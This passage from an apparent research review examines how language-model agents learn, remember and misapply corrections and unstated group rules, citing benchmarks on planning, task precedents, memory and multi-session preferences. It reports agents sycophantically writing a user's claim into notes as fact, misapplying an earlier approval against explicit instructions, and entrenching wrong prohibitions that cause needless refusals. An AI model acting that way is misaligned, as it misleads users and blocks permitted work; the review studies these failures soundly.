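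Woo and colleagues scored the model's next action and whether it completed the same task, so they measured repair. Their notes came from software rather than a person and stated the right response outright, so the model had no rule to infer. Still, the results give testers a reason to keep a correction in the same position when they compare different wordings. They also raise the possibility that a coding agent would respond differently to the same objection depending on whether it appears in a user's message or in a file the agent opens.

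### Corrections that help with new problems

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, tested whether corrections help with new mazes and other planning puzzles, without further feedback. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a plan for a training problem.
2. A simulator finds the first impossible move, such as walking through a wall, and ignores the rest of the plan, since there is no valid position after an impossible move.
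3. The researchers add a correction to the prompt, showing which moves were possible at that point.
4. After 60 training problems, they freeze the prompt and test the model on 100 new problems.

The standard version presents each correction as an example in code. In another version, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the corrections as plain-language notes. The table gives its results on 10-by-10 mazes. A valid plan contains no impossible moves but may stop short of the goal.

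| Map drawn in the prompt? | Measure | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Valid plans | 26% | 63% |
| Yes | Valid plans that reach the goal | 19% | 59% |
| No | Valid plans | 4% | 55% |
| No | Valid plans that reach the goal | 0% | 53% |

The corrections clearly helped with new problems, most of all when the model had no map. But Haiku didn't need them to learn that people can't walk through walls. In a published sample prompt, each problem gives only a start and a goal, and the problems appear to share one maze. So the corrections may have given the model the locations of walls, one at a time, rather than a general rule.

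A comparison using the code format supports this interpretation. Without a map, Haiku reached the goal in 30 percent of problems when the prompt contained corrections of its first errors, and in 8 percent when it contained correct examples from random positions. With a map, the figures were 57 and 51 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage of corrections over random examples was thus larger when the model had no map of the walls.

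Some evidence suggests that corrections also help on problems other than the ones they came from. With corrections from 120 problems in 10-by-10 mazes, DeepSeek V3 raised its success rate on 15-by-15 mazes from 9 to 49 percent. Kumar and Cohen suggest that the corrections teach patterns, for example that the only possible moves are north and south when walls block east and west. The corrections may also have taught the model to check each move more carefully. Nobody asked the models to state what they had learned.

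The simulator's corrections were always right, whereas many colleagues sometimes give wrong ones. When Kumar and Cohen randomly corrupted half of the simulator's corrections, Haiku's success rate with a map fell from 55 to 35 percent. This was still higher than the 19 percent it scored without corrections in the plain-language test, although that test used a different prompt format.

### When a corrected task becomes a precedent

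An agent that has corrected its work on one task may draw the wrong lesson for the next. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) took tasks that an agent had failed and gave it feedback from a simulated user until its work was accepted. They then gave the agent a different task, along with a record of the earlier one. The record either stopped at the failure or continued through the repair, and it was either a full history or a list of "skills" (procedures and checks that a model had extracted from the history).

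The experiment used 100 pairs of tasks from ThinkingBox, which simulates insurance and consulting workflows, and 100 from APEX, which covers banking, law and consulting. The table shows the percentage of new tasks that the agent completed acceptably.

| Record of the earlier task | ThinkingBox | APEX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 47 |
| Full history, failure only | 23 | 45 |
| Full history, with repair | 67 | 45 |
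| Skills, failure only | 35 | 44 |
| Skills, with repair | 64 | 45 |

In ThinkingBox, adding the repair to the full history raised the success rate by 44 points. Only 25 of those points were a gain over having no record at all, because the record of the failure had made the agent worse. In APEX, the repaired record brought no overall benefit, and the results were similar when the agent also inherited files from the earlier task.

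The difference probably depends on whether the two tasks share a rule. ThinkingBox requires an agent to open a ticket, do the work and then close the ticket, whatever it decides about the customer. The agent broke this procedure in 55 of 100 tasks with the failure-only history and in two with the repaired history. In one pair, the second customer's eligibility differed from the first's, so copying the earlier decision would have been wrong. The agent correctly rejected the request and still followed the ticket procedure.

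In an APEX case with the opposite outcome, a user had approved calculating the present value of future income as if the money arrived at the end of each year. The next task explicitly required a mid-year calculation. The agent calculated both versions but reported the end-of-year one because the record described it as approved by the user, treating a choice that was right for one task as a rule for all of them. It had passed this task without any record and with every version of the failure-only record, but it failed with every version of the repaired record.

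Zhang and Lin ran each combination only once. The gains in ThinkingBox are statistically significant if tasks are treated as independent, but not if related tasks are grouped and the analysis corrects for all 24 comparisons. The simulated user had access to the automatic checker's diagnosis, so its feedback was probably more precise than a typical person's. The simulated user may have told the agent outright to open a ticket, in which case the agent only had to infer when that rule applied.

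### Which achievement each study measures

| Study | What the researchers test after the correction | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified requests | The final answer to the same request | Repair |
| Regular expressions | The same pattern, on partly new strings | Repair, and to some extent the rule |
| Failed tool calls | The next action and the rest of the same task | Repair |
| Maze planning | New routes and larger mazes | Use in new cases |
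| Repaired business tasks | A different task | Use in new cases, including misuse |

Only the regular-expression task tests a rule directly, and in that task the rule is the output the model was asked to write. A fuller test of a house rule would tell the agent "Not in that folder", ask it to state the rule, and then give it the four new cases. If the agent stated one rule and followed another, a stated-rule control could show whether it had trouble applying rules of this kind.

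Because the correction fits all five rules, asking a question is often the best response. When Lin and colleagues instructed models to ask about unclear requests, the share that committed to a wrong reading fell from 42.5 percent to zero. An agent that asked the maintainer, "Is that because it's a script?" could rule out several possibilities without breaking another rule.

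## Whether an inferred rule survives long episodes and new sessions

An agent can follow an inferred rule only while the rule, or the evidence for it, is in the model's input. The input has a limited length, and a new session normally starts without anything from the last one. Suppose the agent whose maintainer objected to a script in the `shared` folder has correctly inferred that no scripts belong there. A week later, in a new session, it has to save another script.

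If nothing has carried the rule over, the agent has lost it. Its weights haven't changed, so it starts from the same defaults as before and may well choose `shared` again.

Another agent keeps a running summary of its work and rewrites it every few steps. The rule survives only if each rewrite includes it. One rewrite might shorten "no scripts in `shared`" to "avoid `shared`", which would also rule out price lists, and the agent could no longer check the shortened rule against the maintainer's original words.

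An agent can also store the rule as a note outside the input and search its notes when a new request arrives. A request to automate the monthly currency report mentions neither scripts nor folders, so the search may miss the note. Even if the search finds it, the agent still has to recognize that the rule applies.

| Failure | What the agent has kept | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting the rule | Nothing about `shared` | Saves the new script in `shared` |
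| Entrenching a wrong rule | "No new files in `shared`" | Refuses to save a price list there |
| Keeping a rule the group has dropped | "No scripts in `shared`", although the maintainers now allow them | Goes on saving scripts in `tools` |

Forgetting a rule leads to breaches, which the group can sanction. The other two failures in this example lead to needless caution, which nobody sanctions, so those failures can last much longer. Research on all three mostly uses one user's preferences, or lessons about how to complete a task, as a stand-in for a group's rules.

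### Lessons that are still in the input

A model may fail to act on a lesson even before it leaves the input. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, tested this with 17 models and 300 short conversations. Each conversation teaches something, changes the subject and then presents a situation where the lesson matters, without a reminder. Only the model's first answer counts. The conversations form three equal groups, named after kinds of human memory that work without deliberate recall:

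- Procedural memory concerns new routines. In one item, the assistant explains that a command called `copy_file` takes the destination first and the source second. After a series of other questions about files, the user asks how to copy an image to a backup folder. Copy commands usually take the source first, so a model that falls back on habit gets this wrong.
- Classical conditioning concerns avoiding what has led to a bad result. In one item, a user asks three times for a web address with `http`, and each time the system warns of an insecure protocol. An `https` address then works. After questions about the capital of France and cooking spaghetti, the user asks for an address for their website. The model should use `https` or warn about `http`.
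- Priming concerns the influence of an earlier theme. In one item, the model sees a vivid paragraph about a volcanic eruption and a technical note about color printing, then suggests three code names for a data-compression library. A control version replaces the volcano with library classification. GPT-4o-mini scores, from 0 to 100, how much the volcano influenced the names.

The conditioning items are closest to house rules, because the warning works like a sanction and nobody states the rule. But many models probably prefer `https` anyway, and Qin and colleagues report no version without the warnings, so some successes may reflect prior knowledge rather than learning from the warnings. The procedural items state the rule outright. The priming items involve no rule, and a high score on them means an irrelevant paragraph affected the answer.

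| Model | Procedural memory | Classical conditioning | Priming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.7 | 67.0 | 49.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 75.3 | 64.0 | 49.7 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.7 | 41.7 | 48.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.7 | 35.7 | 44.1 | 43.5 |

No model scored above 66 percent overall, partly because every model scored between 42 and 52 on priming. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 73 percent on the other two parts. Five doctoral students scored 100 percent on all three parts, but their priming score is hard to interpret because the highest band in the scoring guide ends at 95. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

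A whole conversation has about 500 tokens, so the lesson is still in the input at the test, and these failures don't come from losing the evidence. Lengthening the distraction from about 200 to 500 tokens lowered average procedural accuracy from 58.4 to 50.1 percent, but lengthening it further to 2,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than one additional point.

The researchers also stored the exact lesson by hand in the memory system Mem0, which is close to a control condition where the model is told the rule. DeepSeek-R1's conditioning score barely changed, from 69.7 to 70.0, so its remaining failures came from not acting on the lesson. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 35.7 to 76.0, which suggests that a weaker model can improve a lot when it is given the lesson instead of having to infer it.

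### Rules of the form "do not"

Qin and colleagues also found that models succeeded at 17.6 percent of tasks that required them to hold back a behavior and 75.0 percent of tasks that required them to favor an option. For example, they learned to avoid jargon only 4 percent of the time but chose the right directory 72 percent of the time.

If this gap is general, it matters for house rules because many of them are prohibitions. To follow "no scripts in `shared`", the agent must suppress a habit without being given an alternative, whereas "save scripts in `tools`" specifies what to do.

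But the tasks differ in other ways too. An error message after a file operation points to the directory, while a confused user may not make clear that jargon is the problem, so the models may never have inferred the lesson about jargon. The two kinds of task are also hard to separate, since avoiding `http` and preferring `https` can be the same behavior, and the paper doesn't list which tasks belong to which kind. A fairer test would teach the same prohibition twice, once with an acceptable alternative and once without.

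Rewording a prohibition as a positive instruction might help an agent follow it, but could also change the rule. An agent that remembers only "save scripts in `tools`" would avoid saving them in `reports`, even though the maintainer never objected to that.

### Twenty sessions with the same user

Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, tested whether agents forget between sessions. Llama-3.3-70B simulated 100 users, each with three preferences, such as answers of at most three sentences or a one-line summary at the end. Each user worked with an agent on five sets of problems, in areas such as mathematics and medicine, with 20 sessions per set and one problem per session. When the agent violated a preference, the user stated it and refused to continue until the agent complied.

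An agent with memory updated its notes about the user after each session and received them at the start of the next. The table shows results for an agent that also ran on Llama-3.3-70B.

| What the agent had | Problems solved | Corrections per session |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 41.8% | 2.98 |
| The Mem0 memory system | 43.3% | 2.19 |
| Its own notes on the user | 46.4% | 1.96 |
| The user's preferences from the start | 46.3% | 1.61 |

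The last row, an average over the five sets of problems, is a control in which the agent was told the preferences. The notes prevented about three quarters as many corrections as telling the agent the preferences did. But an agent that was told them still needed more than half as many corrections as one without memory, so much of the problem was following the preferences rather than remembering them.

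The notes reduced corrections fastest in the first five sessions. They helped Qwen2.5-7B solve more problems only after the researchers trained it to write more complete ones. The model solved 36.2 percent of problems without notes, 35.2 percent with notes before this training, and 39.6 percent with notes afterward.

After 20 sessions, the notes averaged 216 tokens, compared with about 21,700 for the full conversations. The Llama agent solved 50 percent of medical problems with notes and 44 percent with the full history. In Learn2Play Bench, however, full records worked better than summaries on most measures. The results may differ because a stated preference fits in one sentence, while a game's hidden rule may depend on details that a summary omits.

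The user's refusal to continue resembles the sanction in Wynn and colleagues' debate group, but here the user also explains what was wrong, so the benchmark tests how well agents retain one person's stated preferences rather than whether they can infer a group's rule. In a smaller study with 19 people, memory shortened conversations over three sessions, but participants found remembered preferences less effective than ones they restated.

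### Habits inferred from scattered evidence

Users don't always state what they want, and the evidence for a habit may be spread over many sessions. *HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains histories of this kind for 114 simulated users, with 37,152 sessions about food, finance, software and travel. It also contains 3,328 questions, each with four possible actions.

In one food example, the assistant offers a user two ways of cutting raw vegetables, half-moons or diagonal slivers. Forty-two sessions later, the user chooses "the second option", the slivers, and later uses it again. For a shared platter that people eat one piece at a time, however, the user accepts small cubes. The user then accepts half-moons for one particular lunch container, but says this shouldn't become a general practice. The correct cut for a new platter is cubes, because a shared platter falls outside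 the usual habit and the half-moons were a single exception. The scope of a house rule can be just as hard to reconstruct.

The table shows average accuracy over the four domains, where random guessing would score 25 percent.

| What the model received | Qwen3-235B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Output of the best of eight memory methods | 33.1% | 33.6% |
| Sessions found by the best simple search | 32.5% | 33.2% |
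| A compressed version of the history | 31.0% | 42.0% |
| The relevant evidence, selected in advance | 49.0% | – |
| The habit itself and the required action | 98.9% | – |

The memory systems helped only a little more than a simple search. Part of the difficulty was finding the evidence. In a related test with Qwen3-32B, the first five sessions a method retrieved included at least one relevant session about 40 percent of the time, but covered only 11 to 14 percent of all relevant sessions.

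Even with the right evidence in the input, Qwen3-235B chose the right action only about half the time. Two human reviewers who read selected evidence gave the intended answer almost every time for food, finance and software, and in about 89 percent of their answers for travel, so the evidence was usually sufficient. The model's remaining errors therefore came largely from failing to work out the habit and its limits. The last row doesn't measure this precisely, because it also reveals the required action.

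The benchmark tests whether an agent can combine weak evidence, recognize exceptions and notice when an old pattern no longer applies, all of which an agent also needs to do for house rules. It doesn't test whether an agent can distinguish a rule from a regularity, because the patterns are individual habits that nobody enforces.

### How a wrong rule outlasts the evidence against it

An agent with a running summary bases each new version on the old one:

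new summary = f(task, old summary, last action, current observation)

Any mistake in the old summary therefore becomes part of the input for the next one. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) follows two such mistakes through one run of a simulated task. The summary placed the agent in a bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance, but the current observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The next summary corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot.

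That claim persisted through several updates, although the agent kept observing an empty pot. It then became ambiguous and disappeared without an explicit correction. The location was corrected but later became wrong again. Choi and colleagues selected this run after the fact, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often. They also compared four additional training objectives, the best of which raised the average score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0. They didn't measure whether that objective made the summaries more accurate.

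A wrong rule could persist as in the pot example, though that example doesn't involve a rule. If an agent's summary includes "no new files in `shared`" and a colleague adds a price list there, the agent might record the new file correctly and still keep the ban. In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong belief likewise survived many rewrites.

Deleting a wrong rule may not get rid of it permanently either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent believes that `shared` is closed to new files, so it saves everything in `tools`. Its records accumulate successful tasks that all used `tools`. If somebody deletes the rule and the agent later learns from these records, it may infer the same rule again.

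To limit this, Wang and colleagues designed a memory that keeps records of past tasks and their outcomes but no general lessons. For each new task, the agent either uses relevant records directly or writes guidance from them that it discards afterward. They tested this design with each of three models on household tasks, online shopping and elementary science.

| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success |
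|---|---|
| Records, with temporary guidance when useful | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records and inferred lessons | 49.3% |
| Inferred lessons only | 49.0% |

In a more direct comparison, the agent always wrote guidance, and the researchers varied only whether it kept the guidance for later tasks. Discarding it raised the success rate in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, from 26.7 to 54.7 percent.

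This is good evidence that storing inferred lessons can hurt, but weaker evidence that reproduced errors are the reason. A stored lesson might be correct for one task and unsuitable for the next, and the researchers found only associations between earlier and later faulty lessons. Temporary guidance also has a drawback for house rules, because an agent that discards the rule about `shared` has to find the session with the maintainer's objection every time it saves a script. The HABIT-Bench results suggest that the agent would often miss that session.

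### Correcting the conversation or the note

A user can also cause an agent to store a wrong rule by insisting on it. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with users against their better judgment. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied what happens when an agent writes a user's wrong claim into its notes. They ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user makes a claim in one session, and the agent then answers three related questions in a new session, with only its notes carried over.

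In one case, a user insists that throwing away belongings is never right and calls the alternative "Sentimental Archiving". The agent records this as the user's preference. In a second chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method, but the agent still writes that the client should catalog every item under "Sentimental Archiving".

On the main measure, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6 percent where it hadn't. The agents decided what to save, so they may have saved mostly the claims they were already inclined to accept. But a strong instruction not to save claims lowered the rate to that of runs without a saved note, which suggests that the note itself has an effect. In 38.8 percent of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by presenting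 an opinion as a fact.

Newer models failed less often overall. GPT-6 Sol relied on the claim in 15 percent of runs in Hermes-Agent and 13 percent in OpenClaw, compared with 71 and 53 percent for GPT-5.5. A saved note still more than doubled the newer models' failure rate.

Mao and colleagues then tested remedies on MiniMax-M3. Editing the stored note reduced reliance on the claim from 36.3 to 30.3 percent in Hermes-Agent and from 37.9 to 31.6 percent in OpenClaw. Correcting the agent in conversation helped less. A correction may fix the current work, as in the tests of corrections within a task, but the old claim returns in the next session if the agent doesn't also change its note.

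Editing the note removed only about a sixth of the failures, perhaps partly because some of the follow-up questions lead models toward the claim even without a note. The study tests how a wrong belief becomes entrenched, and that belief comes from one user's claim rather than a group's rule. The cases closest to a house rule are those where the user presents the claim as a method for all future tasks.

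### Rules that the group has dropped

None of these studies includes a group that abandons a rule. The closest case is in HABIT-Bench, where some users replace their habits. In one finance example, a user chooses procedures in spring 2023 for a lost bank card and for account reviews. Later that spring the user considers replacements for both, but confirms them only in 2025. The agent must say which procedures were in force on May 16, 2023. It will answer wrongly if it remembers only the latest choices, so it has to track when each one took effect.

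With Qwen3-8B, the eight memory methods answered between 23.3 and 25.1 percent of the finance and software questions about timing correctly, no better than guessing. They did about as badly on other questions in these domains, so the scores don't show that changes over time were the main problem. The reported scores also don't show how often a wrong answer reflected an outdated habit.

In these histories, a user who replaces a habit confirms the change. A group, however, may drop a rule by no longer objecting when someone breaks it. An agent that still follows the rule can't learn this from its own behavior, because it never does anything the group would once have objected to. Written rules can also go out of date, as with the outdated instruction files that Xu and Wu tested.

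An ideal learner would trust an old rule less as time passes. Suppose an agent was 98 percent sure of a rule a year ago, and there is a 1 percent chance each week that the group drops it for good. Without new evidence, the agent should now be about 58 percent sure the rule still applies, since 0.98 × 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.58. It can make this adjustment only if its note records the date it last saw the group enforce the rule.
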